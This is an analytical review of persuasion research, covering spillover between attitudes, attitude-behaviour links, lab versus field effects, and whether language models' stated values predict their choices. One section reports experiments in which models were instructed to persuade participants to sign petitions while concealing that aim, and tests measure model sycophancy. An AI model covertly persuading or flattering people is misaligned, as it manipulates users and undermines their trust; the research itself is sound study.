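In the experiment, people saw information about either income inequality or social mobility. Some then read that experts think the two may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own topic but had no clear effect on beliefs about the other, whether or not people had read about the link. Among those who had, the estimates were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so reading about the link may have helped a little. The experimenter chose not to submit the result to a journal, and reports that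 nearly all colleagues who run such trials leave them unpublished. If null results usually go unpublished, published studies will exaggerate how often changing one attitude changes another.

A more personal prompt had a clearer effect in another of Coppock and Green's experiments. They asked people whether they wanted a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted to change spending on education. About 30 percent of the original sample and 24 percent of the replication sample contradicted themselves. The experimenters pointed this out to a random half of them, then asked about five other kinds of spending, such as defense and health care for low-income families. Among those who wanted smaller government, pointing out the contradiction lowered average support for spending by 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.15 in the replication. So few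 people who wanted larger government had contradicted themselves that the result for them was unclear.

These people may have reconsidered their views, or they may have only wanted to avoid another correction. Coppock and Green suggest that something similar explains why politicians hold such consistent opinions. Party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticize politicians whenever they depart from the expected position, so their attitudes could become consistent without a change in one causing a change in another.

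### Does thinking harder spread persuasion further?

According to the elaboration likelihood model, people who think carefully about a message connect their new attitude more firmly to other things they know. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025) therefore predicted in *Extended Persuasion* that persuasion would spread further when people think more. They concluded from two experiments that it does, but their data support a narrower claim.

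In the first experiment, 213 students listed either good or bad things about the Mediterranean diet. Bustos and colleagues measured elaboration by the number of thoughts each student listed, up to seven. The students then rated the diet and, in what they took to be a separate study, gave their opinion of overweight people. Those who had listed good things rated the diet about 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who had listed bad things. Among students who listed many thoughts, those who liked the diet more had a lower opinion of overweight people, but there was no clear relation among students who listed few.

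That difference between students with many and few thoughts is the main evidence for the conclusion, but it is a difference in a correlation. Students already differed in how much they liked the diet, and those who liked it may already have thought less of overweight people. The experimenters controlled only which kind of thoughts a student listed. A test for spillover has to compare opinions about overweight people between students assigned to list good things about the diet and those assigned to list bad things.

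Bustos and colleagues report that the groups' opinions of overweight people differed by about half a point. That difference could easily be chance, and it didn't depend reliably on how many thoughts the students had listed. By the coding the researchers describe, students who had listed good things about the diet had, if anything, a higher opinion of overweight people, which is the opposite direction from the correlation.

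The second experiment, with 157 adults online, controlled elaboration as well. Participants had to remember a number while they read a message for or against coffee. The number had either three digits, which left them free to think, or eleven, which didn't. They then rated coffee and chocolate. This time persuasion did spread. People who had read the message in favor of coffee rated it about 1.0 point higher than people who had read the message against it, and they rated chocolate about 0.6 points higher. But again, elaboration made a clear difference only to the correlation:

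| Question | Diet and overweight people | Coffee and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assigned thoughts or message change the target attitude? | Yes (p < .001) | Yes (p = .003) |
| Did they change the non-target attitude? | Not clearly (p = .117) | Yes (p = .022) |
| Did the two attitudes go together more closely with more elaboration? | Yes (p = .019) | Yes (p = .011) |
| Did the assigned thoughts or message change the non-target attitude more with more elaboration? | No clear sign (p > .37) | No clear sign (p > .34) |

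The correlation could have been higher in the three-digit group simply because people remembering eleven digits probably answer more carelessly, and random error in two ratings weakens the correlation between them. That would happen even if people's opinions of coffee had no influence on their opinions of chocolate.

The experiment was too small to show whether elaboration matters. Even if all of the effect on chocolate had come from people with the short number, a study of this size would have had only about a 64 percent chance of detecting the difference. The effect on chocolate is also hard to interpret because both messages discussed caffeine, which is in chocolate, so readers could have applied the arguments to chocolate directly. In Coppock and Green's terms, that would be an arrow from the message to attitude B.

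### From one group to another

Psychologists have also done many studies on whether getting to know members of one group improves people's views of other groups. They call this improvement the secondary transfer effect. For example, talking with immigrants might make someone view gay people more favorably.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys. *Secondary transfer effects of intergroup contact* (Tausch and colleagues) used surveys of more than 4,000 people in Cyprus, Northern Ireland and Texas. People who had more contact with one group had better views of other groups, even after the analysis accounted for contact with those other groups. But tolerant people may seek out more contact. *A longitudinal test of secondary transfer effects of negative intergroup contact* (Kauff, Kotzur and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,052 people in four samples over time, which helps to show what came first.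 It found no robust evidence of transfer from either good or bad contact.

Randomized experiments are rare. Swart, Lolliot and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evidence for the Secondary Transfer Effect*, ran one with 116 white women at a South African university. Some had a friendly nine-minute conversation with a Black woman working with the researchers, others watched a friend have that conversation over a video link, and a control group did neither. Swart and colleagues report that contact improved attitudes toward Black South Africans, which in turn improved attitudes toward Coloured South Africans (the country's term for people of mixed heritage), and that this second effect was still present a week later.

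"By way of" refers to an indirect effect, which researchers calculate by multiplying two numbers. Suppose contact raises ratings of Black South Africans by 10 points out of 100, and that, within each condition, students who rate Black South Africans one point higher tend to rate Coloured South Africans half a point higher. The indirect effect is then 10 × 0.5 = 5 points, even if students with and without contact give Coloured South Africans identical ratings on average. The 10 comes from a randomized comparison, but the 0.5 is a correlation, which could arise because some people give everyone high ratings. The diet experiment has the same problem.

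Swart and colleagues also review field experiments that lasted longer. In Jaffa, classes from Jewish and Palestinian Israeli schools took part in exchanges for a school year. Fifteen months after the program ended, its effects extended to the children's views of Ethiopians. At an American university, students randomly assigned a Black roommate came to think better of Latinos, and those assigned a Latino roommate came to think better of Black people. Asian American roommates, however, tended to make students' views of other groups more negative. Over several months, such students may also make friends from other groups, so direct experience could have changed their views of those groups. In the European Association of Social Psychology's notice *Meta-analysis on the Secondary Transfer Effect (STE)* (2026), researchers were still asking in March 2026 for unpublished studies to include in a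 meta-analysis.

### From one act to another

Most of the experiments on behavior concern the environment. A city might, for example, persuade residents to recycle and then see whether they also save water. The spillover could be positive, if recycling leads people to think of themselves as environmentalists, or negative, if they feel they have done their share.

In *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019) found that encouraging one pro-environmental behavior raised people's intentions to do another by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect on actual behavior was −0.03, and the effect on support for environmental policies was −0.01. If half of people already did something, an effect of 0.17 would raise that share to about 57 percent, while an effect of −0.03 would lower it to about 49 percent. An experimenter who asked only about intentions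 would therefore find spillover that does not appear in behavior.

Positive spillover was most likely when the two behaviors were similar, and when the campaign appealed to people's own reasons for acting. (A payment for recycling gives nobody a reason to save water.)

### How far apart can the topics be?

Similarity matters for attitudes toward groups as well. Pettigrew's *Secondary Transfer Effect of Contact* (2009), which used repeated German surveys of the same people, found transfer only to groups that resembled the group people had contact with in stereotypes, status or stigma. In an experiment by Joyce and Harwood that Swart and colleagues describe, people watched a video of a volunteer border patrolman meeting a family of illegal immigrants. The video changed views of groups related to illegal immigrants, but not of white people or the elderly.

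Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, most directly tested whether changing one attitude has more effect on attitudes closer to it in a network. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they measured people's attitudes and used the answers to estimate a network of attitudes for the whole sample. Before the experiment, they used this network to predict which attitudes would change and by how much. They then tried to change some people's attitudes on terrorism, crime or banking. The target attitudes changed and so did others, and attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

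This is compatible with Coppock and Green's results, because the topics of their op-eds were far apart for most people. In the Lucid panel, answers on different topics did not correlate at all. But closeness could also matter because a message may affect closer attitudes directly, rather than through the attitude it targets. A message about crime, for example, is more likely to contain something relevant to policing than to farm subsidies. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found, however, that changes in the target attitude generally accounted for changes in the others, though that analysis also depends on non-randomized correlations.

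If change does pass from one attitude to the next, it should shrink quickly. Suppose a message moves its target by 0.4 standard deviations, and each link in the network passes on 30 percent of a change:

| Steps from the target | Effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | about 1,100 |
| 2 | 0.036 | about 12,000 |
| 3 | 0.011 | about 135,000 |

The last column shows the experiment size needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The 30 percent is generous compared with the op-ed study, yet after three steps the effect is already too small for almost any experiment to detect. A person's opinions about online privacy and how they research diabetes treatments are probably at least three steps apart.

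## Does changing an attitude change behavior, inside and outside the laboratory?

Persuading people about one subject rarely changes what they do about another, and it may not change what they do about the same subject either. For example, a leaflet can make residents more favorable toward recycling without making them recycle more.

### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose that attitudes toward recycling correlate .4 with how much people recycle. Two very different towns could produce that figure. In the first, attitude directly affects recycling and nothing else links the two, so raising everyone's attitude by one standard deviation would raise recycling by 0.4 standard deviations. In the second town, most of the link comes from habit. Residents who have recycled for years have come to approve of it, and they also carry on doing it. Say that habit correlates .6 with attitude, that each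 standard deviation of habit adds 0.5 to recycling, and that each standard deviation of attitude adds only 0.1. The correlation between attitude and recycling is then

0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40.

A leaflet would have four times as much effect on recycling in the first town as in the second, but a survey that measured only attitudes and recycling couldn't show this difference.

Researchers often adjust for past behavior when they test whether attitudes predict later behavior. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, averaged the results of six meta-analyses of studies that measured behavior some time after attitudes. Attitudes correlated .30 with later behavior across 426 studies, but only .14 in the 239 that adjusted for past behavior. For intentions, the correlation fell from .42 to .22 with the same adjustment.

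The lower figures aren't clean estimates of cause and effect either. If a resident's attitude helped create the habit, adjusting for the habit removes some of the attitude's influence. Researchers also tend to measure past and future behavior with the same questions, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Estimating the attitude's effect takes an experiment because, as Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, how well something predicts behavior doesn't tell you how much behavior would change if you changed it.

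### Festinger's mothers and foremen

In 1963, Festinger searched at length for experiments on whether changing an attitude changes behavior. He found three studies, and one of them, on frightening lectures about dental care, was relevant only after he reinterpreted it.

The most informative of the three concerned toilet training. Interviewers asked mothers of babies aged three to twelve months when training should begin. Three weeks later, a random half of the mothers read a pamphlet that argued for waiting until 24 months. The interviewers asked everyone's opinion again at that point and six months later, and about a year after the first interview they asked when training had actually begun. By then, 68 of the 92 mothers who completed all four interviews had started. The table shows how far their later answers were from the age they had first given, in months:

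| | Pamphlet | No pamphlet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion at the second interview | +2.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Opinion six months later | +1.6 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Actual start | +1.2 | +2.0 | −0.8 |

The data are too weak to support Festinger's conclusion that a clear and lasting change of opinion had no effect on behavior. At the last interview the children were roughly 15 to 24 months old, so mothers following the pamphlet's advice would not have started yet, and the table leaves them out. It is better to compare the share of mothers who had started, which was 34 of 45 with the pamphlet and 34 of 47 without it. The share was slightly higher with the pamphlet, the opposite of the intended effect, but with so few mothers, the pamphlet could have lowered the share by as much as 15 percentage points or raised it by as much as 21.

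In the other study, foremen took a two-week course on treating their workers with trust and warmth, and by the end they valued consideration more. Back at work, they behaved much like foremen who hadn't taken the course, and those who had finished most recently were less considerate than the untrained group. Festinger calls the untrained foremen comparable but doesn't mention random assignment, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

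### Experiments that changed intentions

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, significantly strengthened their intentions, and then measured their behavior. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. If half of people already do something, an increase of 0.36 standard deviations would raise that share to 64 percent.

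So changed intentions do go with changed behavior, at a discount. How large a discount is harder to say, because a treatment can affect behavior without going through intentions. Conner and Norman describe a useful comparison from the same review. Another 15 experiments had failed to change intentions significantly (0.07 on average), and yet behavior in them changed by 0.20. If we take that as what treatments achieve by other means, then an extra 0.59 standard deviations of intention brought an extra 0.16 of behavior:

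(0.36 − 0.20) / (0.66 − 0.07) = 0.27.

That is half the ratio we get by dividing 0.36 by 0.66. It is a rough estimate, since the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because experimenters can assign people to a treatment but not to an intention. Of the techniques in the review, offering incentives had the largest effect on intentions. If a gym pays people to come, they will probably intend to come and then do so, but the money could have caused both the intention and the visit.

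Conner and Norman also report reviews of other experiments that successfully changed attitudes or intentions. In standard deviations, the averages were:

| What the treatments changed | Number | Effect on it | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 87 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Intentions, any behavior | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions to exercise or eat healthily | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Intentions to exercise | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

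The first row makes changing attitudes look surprisingly effective. A study could enter that review if it measured either intentions or behavior afterward, so the two effects may come from different sets of studies. The reviewers also included only treatments that had succeeded in changing attitudes. A separate review covered 70 treatments that aimed to change attitudes, whether or not they succeeded, and found an average effect on attitudes of 0.24, about half as large. A council planning a leaflet should expect an effect closer to 0.24.

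Changed attitudes also had more effect when people were trying to do more of something than when they were trying to do less, and more effect on occasional acts, such as cancer screening, than on frequent ones, such as eating. Webb and Sheeran similarly found weaker effects on behavior that tends to become habitual or that people had little control over, and at follow-ups of more than about 11 weeks.

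Some experiments follow the whole sequence from message to attitude to behavior. In one that Conner and Norman describe, female students who used tanning beds got either a booklet about the risks or nothing. A month later, those who got the booklet liked tanning less, and after six months they were tanning less. The experimenters calculated that the change in attitude accounted for the change in tanning. But the evidence that one change caused the other is correlational, as it is in the research on contact between groups.

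### Which message wins, and whether any message works

Campaigners can seldom follow people for six months before choosing a leaflet. They usually test two drafts on people's attitudes or intentions and print the winner. O’Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, asked whether this is safe. He compared results within 317 studies of 22 kinds of variation in messages, and found that the advantage of one version over another was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. Intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. (Asking people to judge how effective a message would be is much less reliable. In an earlier review of 151 pairs of messages, such judgments picked the better one only 58 percent of the time.)

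O'Keefe's studies compare two messages, so they are evidence about whether an easily collected measure ranks messages correctly, not about whether either message changes behavior. Suppose 42 percent of residents recycle after getting leaflet A and 40 percent after leaflet B. If 30 percent would have recycled without a leaflet, both leaflets work well. If 41 percent would have, A raises recycling by only 1 point and B lowers it by 1. The gap between the leaflets is 2 points in both cases, so a group that gets no leaflet is needed to tell them apart. Webb and Sheeran's experiments had such comparison groups, so they are evidence about whether treatments work at all.

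Differences in persuasiveness between messages also tend to be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, put the typical difference at a correlation of about .10, or 0.2 standard deviations, and found that the version that does better on average doesn't reliably do better the next time. An experiment needs almost 400 people per message to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With fewer people, chance will strongly affect how the messages rank on any measure, and two measures can rank different messages first even if attitudes and behavior respond in the same way.

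### Petitions

Language models have made it practical to run large experiments on conversations in which the model does the persuading. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such conversations on both attitudes and actions. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026.

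Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it, then had a typed conversation with a model for about seven minutes on average. For most, the model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked with a model about something neutral, such as fluoride or recycling. Everyone rated their support again and then had the chance to sign. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and agreed to hear from the organization.

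| Effect of the persuasive conversation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organization and not to an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | not measured |

In the first study, participants could also raise money by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks. The effect was no longer significant when Hackenburg and colleagues left out a petition on child poverty.

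Attitudes changed much less than signing did. In the second study, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The 19.7-percentage-point increase in signing is equivalent to about half a standard deviation, if 30 to 50 percent of people would have signed anyway. With a correlation of .4 between attitude and behavior, a 0.15 rise in attitude would predict a rise of only 0.06 standard deviations in behavior, or about 2 percentage points. Most of the effect on signing must therefore have come from something other than higher ratings of support.

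The simplest possible explanation is that participants signed because the model asked them to. People often do small favors on request, and nobody asked the control group. Some prompts were designed to exploit this compliance, for example by leading participants through a series of small commitments or helping them plan when and how they would act. Participants were also being paid to take part, and the form was one click away. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the acts took little effort and that few people outside a paid survey would spend seven minutes with a persuasive model.

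### What the missing correlation can bear

Hackenburg and colleagues next looked at whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Across experimental conditions, they correlated the effect on support for the petition with the effect on signing. In the first study, which had 15 conditions (five models with three kinds of prompt each), the correlation was .05 (p = .85). In the second, which had eight conditions, one for each persuasion strategy, it was .18 (p = .68).

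Thousands of people took part, but the precision of these correlations depends mainly on the number of conditions. To find a 95 percent confidence interval, we can convert the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n data points. With r = .05 and n = 15, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29. The interval for z runs from −0.52 to 0.62, and converting the ends back gives a correlation anywhere from −.47 to .55. For the second study the interval is −.60 to .79, which excludes very little. Pooling the two gives .09, with an interval from −.37 to .51. (The method assumes that the conditions are independent, which is only roughly true when several share a model or a prompt.)

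The results are evidence against a very close relationship, but there could still be a moderate one, positive or negative. With 15 conditions, the first study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of about .67.

Sampling error further reduces the first study's sensitivity. Each condition had about 430 people, so chance alone would shift its signing rate by about 2.4 points. If the true differences between conditions were no bigger than that, the measured effects on signing would have a reliability of about .5, and even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about .7. The second study had about 1,000 people per strategy, and its eight strategies differed in their effect on signing by more than chance would produce. The test statistic was 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance, which implies that about two thirds of the variation between strategies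 was real. Noise is therefore less of a problem in the second study, but it has only eight data points.

Two other findings in the same experiments are better evidence that attitudes and signing respond to different things. In the first study, prompts that told the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but they did no better at getting signatures (12 points against 13). In the second study, the same strategy had the largest effect on attitudes of the eight tested and the smallest effect on signing. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while the other seven averaged about 20. The gap of 4 points has an interval of roughly 0.7 to 7.3, so it is probably real but could be quite small. Hackenburg and colleagues registered this comparison before they ran the second study, so they are unlikely to have chosen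 it after seeing the results.

They also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. This means a conversation could change attitudes without changing behavior, or the reverse. In an invented example, 100 residents rate a petition 3 out of 7 and another 100 rate it 6. One conversation raises the first group's rating to 4 and doesn't affect the second group. Average support rises by half a point, but perhaps nobody new signs, because people who are neutral about a petition have little reason to. Another conversation changes no ratings but gets 40 of the supporters to sign on the spot. A researcher who measured only attitudes would pick the first conversation, even though the second would be more useful to a campaigner.

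This seems to contradict O'Keefe, whose evidence suggests that the message that changes attitudes more usually changes behavior more too. The intervals are wide, so the conflict is less sharp than it looks. The situations may also differ. A more convincing message should produce more action when people fail to act because they aren't convinced. But sometimes, as with most petitions, plenty of people are already convinced and just haven't acted yet, so what matters is whether someone asks them. O'Keefe's result would then hold only for the first kind of behavior, though neither set of studies tests this directly.

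### Models against professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers, took part in two experiments, one on attitudes and one on donations.

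In the first experiment, 19 canvassers tried to change people's views on UK policies. The canvassers shifted agreement by 6.9 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat, and the models shifted it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95 percent interval 4.3 to 7.5). In the second, 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity their firm had raised money for between 2016 and 2023. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

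The setting favored the models. All the conversations were typed, but canvassers normally work by talking, and they couldn't paste in prepared text. In the experiments with debaters, the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better at changing attitudes than debaters who had had extra coaching. The donation experiment had no slowed-down model, so we don't know whether speed and length explain that advantage too. Neither advantage stayed large. Five months or more after the conversations about policies, the models' lead over human persuaders on attitudes was 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

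Models can beat canvassers on both attitudes and donations even though effects on the two were uncorrelated, because that correlation was measured only between persuasive model conversations. For example, if three prompts shifted attitudes by 12, 13 and 14 points and donations by 20, 23 and 20 pence, the correlation across the three would be zero. Adding a canvasser who achieved 7 points and 7 pence would raise it to .95. Something that helps with every kind of persuasion, such as writing quickly and at length, can give models an advantage over people on both measures even if it hardly varies between prompts.

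The model also had different instructions in the two experiments. To change attitudes, the researchers had it use the fact-heavy approach that works best for that purpose. To raise donations, they told it to explain what a gift to the charity would achieve, because the petition study had found that approach effective for prompting action. The results therefore show that suitably instructed models can outdo these canvassers at both tasks, but not that people gave more because their attitudes had changed.

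### From the laboratory to the doorstep

Paid participants who chat with a persuader and then answer questions are in much the same position as the students in older persuasion experiments. In 1959 Carl Hovland tried to explain why such experiments found larger effects than surveys did. Experimenters often reported that a third to a half of an audience, or more, had changed their opinions. A survey of voters during the 1940 US presidential campaign found that only about 5 percent had changed their position.

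Hovland argued that experiments and surveys measured different things, and that both could be right. Experimenters ensure everyone gets the message, but in ordinary life people mostly come across messages they already agree with, or none at all. Experimenters usually ask for opinions right away, while survey interviewers may ask weeks later. Experimenters also choose topics on which a single message might work. Survey researchers tend to ask about matters such as voting, which are tied to people's families, friends and long-held loyalties.

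These differences multiply. Suppose a leaflet's effect on people who are required to read it fades from 10 points to 4 in a month. If only one household in ten reads the leaflet, the average for the whole town is then up by 0.4 points, or by 0.2 on a subject where people are half as easy to persuade. A survey would miss a change that small, even though the experiment was sound. The petition and canvassing experiments used real political subjects, which partly addresses Hovland's third point, but their main results still come from people who were paid for their attention and responded within minutes.

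Differences in exposure and timing would make field effects smaller than laboratory effects but wouldn't reverse them. In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* (1999), Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman compared laboratory and field effects on 38 topics in psychology, drawn from 21 meta-analyses, and found that they corresponded well. Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) made 217 such comparisons from 82 meta-analyses and found more mixed results. Laboratory and field results agreed most closely in the psychology of work. Effects from social psychology were the most likely to reverse direction between the laboratory and the field.

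Small effects can change sign between the laboratory and the field by chance. According to The Psychologist's account of Mitchell's work, social psychology has far more small laboratory effects than the psychology of work does. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations in both settings, a field experiment with 100 people in each group will come out negative about 24 percent of the time. With a true effect of 0.5, that would almost never happen. Mitchell compared averages over several studies, which vary less than the results of single experiments, so chance may not explain all of the reversals. Either way, a small laboratory effect of persuasion is a weak basis for predicting even the direction of a field effect.

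Elections provide the largest body of field evidence on persuasion itself. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns had contacted a random selection of voters, for example by visiting, phoning or writing to them. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found effects in two unusual situations. In one, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had put great effort into finding voters who might be persuaded. In the other, the campaign contacted voters long before the election and the researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded by election day. We would expect this second result from Hovland's point about delay.

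By election day, most voters know each candidate's party and have heard plenty about both candidates, so a visit adds little. That may be why the same two researchers got such a different result on another subject. In an experiment they published in 2016, 56 canvassers in South Florida talked with voters for about ten minutes about transgender people and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead. In all, 501 voters came to the door. The conversation about transgender people reduced prejudice against them by more than Americans' average prejudice against gay people fell between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later, and support for a law against discrimination had risen too, even after voters heard arguments against it.

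Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments of this kind as a reason to consider canvassers formidable opponents for a model. Several of Hovland's objections don't apply to the Florida experiment, since the canvassers came uninvited to people's homes, the subject was contentious, and the last survey came months later. But the experiment reached only people who opened the door and talked. It also measured what voters said in surveys about transgender people and about the law, so it leaves open whether they later voted or treated anyone differently.

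## Are a language model's stances enough like human attitudes for these findings to apply?

The Florida voters remembered their talk with a canvasser imperfectly and had three months of other experiences before the last survey. A language model either still has the whole conversation in its context window or, in a new session, has none of it unless software saved a note. Because of differences like this, applying each human finding to models requires a separate argument.

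The concept of an attitude applies fairly well to language models. Albarracin and Shavitt think people partly recall their evaluations and partly form them on the spot. Something similar seems true of a model's stance, since the weights make some answers more likely in every conversation and the context window then changes those probabilities in the current one. A stance that someone argues a model into therefore doesn't exist outside that conversation.

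It is less clear what corresponds to a person in tests of language models. Human studies find a correlation of about .4 between attitude and behavior by comparing people with one another. Researchers testing models may compare different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model's answers on many topics. A model's stances may correlate with its choices across topics but not across repeated runs.

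### Stated values and chosen actions

Several studies compare what models state with what they choose, without any attempt to persuade them. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics. In a separate task, the models chose between two descriptions of an action, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, disagreed with social power when the setting was health in Nigeria, but chose the action that expressed it.

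Shen and colleagues conclude that stated values match actions poorly. Their main score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1, and the models' averages ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. Yet statement and action disagreed in only 14 to 19 percent of the 7,392 pairs. The two results fit together because F1, as they calculated it, gives no credit when a model both accepts a value and acts on it, which is by far the most common outcome. For GPT-4o-mini, the published figures imply roughly these counts:

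| | Chose the action expressing the value | Chose the action rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 5,510 | 415 |
| Disagreed with the value | 730 | 740 |

The correlation in this table is about .48, compared with about .24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the better model's choices followed its statements about as closely as people's behavior follows their attitudes, although this correlation compares topics within one model. The task also resembles a question about intentions more than a test of behavior, because the model only picks a description of an action. Some mismatches may come from faulty material, since human raters judged only 88 percent of the sampled actions correct.

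In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used more realistic choices. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions (ValAct-15k), each offering four actions that expressed different values. Ten models answered these and a standard questionnaire about ten values. The importance of each value in the models' questionnaire answers correlated .32 with how often they chose actions expressing it. The correlation was .41 for 47 Americans.

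We can conclude almost nothing from that small difference, because each correlation is based on ten values. At that sample size, a correlation of .41 has a 95 percent interval from about −.3 to .8. Testing ten models doesn't help much, since their choices were almost identical (every pair correlated at .99 or above). LaPiere's study had the same lack of variation.

The values a model appears to hold also depend on the format of its answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of five small open models from their choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and again from the order in which the models presented arguments when told to start with the values they preferred. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly, as did preferences inferred from answers with different numbers of arguments. This is partly a measurement problem, since the order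 of ten arguments depends on readability as well as on what the model favors.

Most of the models in this work are out of date. OpenAI has released several generations since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open models of 2024 also have successors. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the lessons about measurement still apply.

### Matching the question to the task

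The most negative result about models comes from comparing broad measures with specific behavior, the kind of mismatch that misled Wicker's generation. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks that tested risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction that human research predicts, about what chance would produce. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

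Broad traits such as agreeableness also predict single acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Much the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using questions about the specific behavior. For example, they asked 11 models whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, then had the models play it in the same conversation. Answers to the specific questions correlated with behavior at .22 for risk-taking, .47 for sycophancy and .67 for honesty, while the best personality traits correlated at .06 or .07. This is good evidence that the compatibility principle holds for models, at least within one conversation.

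The average correlation for the specific questions was .40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level. That average excludes a test of implicit bias, where the correlation was −.59. They had reasons to expect a negative correlation there, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it, but including the test lowers the average to .25. Results also varied by model, from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

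Part of the correlation comes from the questionnaire itself. Each model did each task 54 times. The runs differed in random settings, instructions, and which of two opposite policies the questions described, such as cautious or bold play. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias, which training seems to have fixed more firmly.

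A language model's stance may be linked to its behavior because the weights produce both, in which case the link should persist in a new conversation. The link may also arise because the model responds to its own earlier answer, which it can still read. Both explanations are possible in tests of carryover, which take place within one conversation, so asking for the stance before the task may create some of the effect.

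Comparing different models gives weaker results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a questionnaire based on how models behave. On one trait related to helpfulness, models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. With only 25 models, the true correlation for human raters could be from about −.2 to .5. The difference between the two kinds of rater is still a reason for caution, because researchers who relied on a model as judge would have reported that self-descriptions match behavior.

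### What would make a stance strong?

Human research on strong attitudes suggests, by analogy, that a model's strong stance should stay the same when someone rewords the question, asks it again or argues against it. The studies below show that researchers can measure this stability, but not that a more stable stance has more effect on a later task.

The easiest way to test a model's stance is to change how the question is presented. A model hardly has a stance on a policy if it agrees only when "agree" is listed first. In the ValAct-15k study, rewording the prompt changed questionnaire scores by an average of 9.3 percent of their mean, compared with 2.5 percent for choices in the dilemmas. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which covered tests of sexism, racism and morality, found that most models became noticeably less consistent when the answer options were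 reversed.

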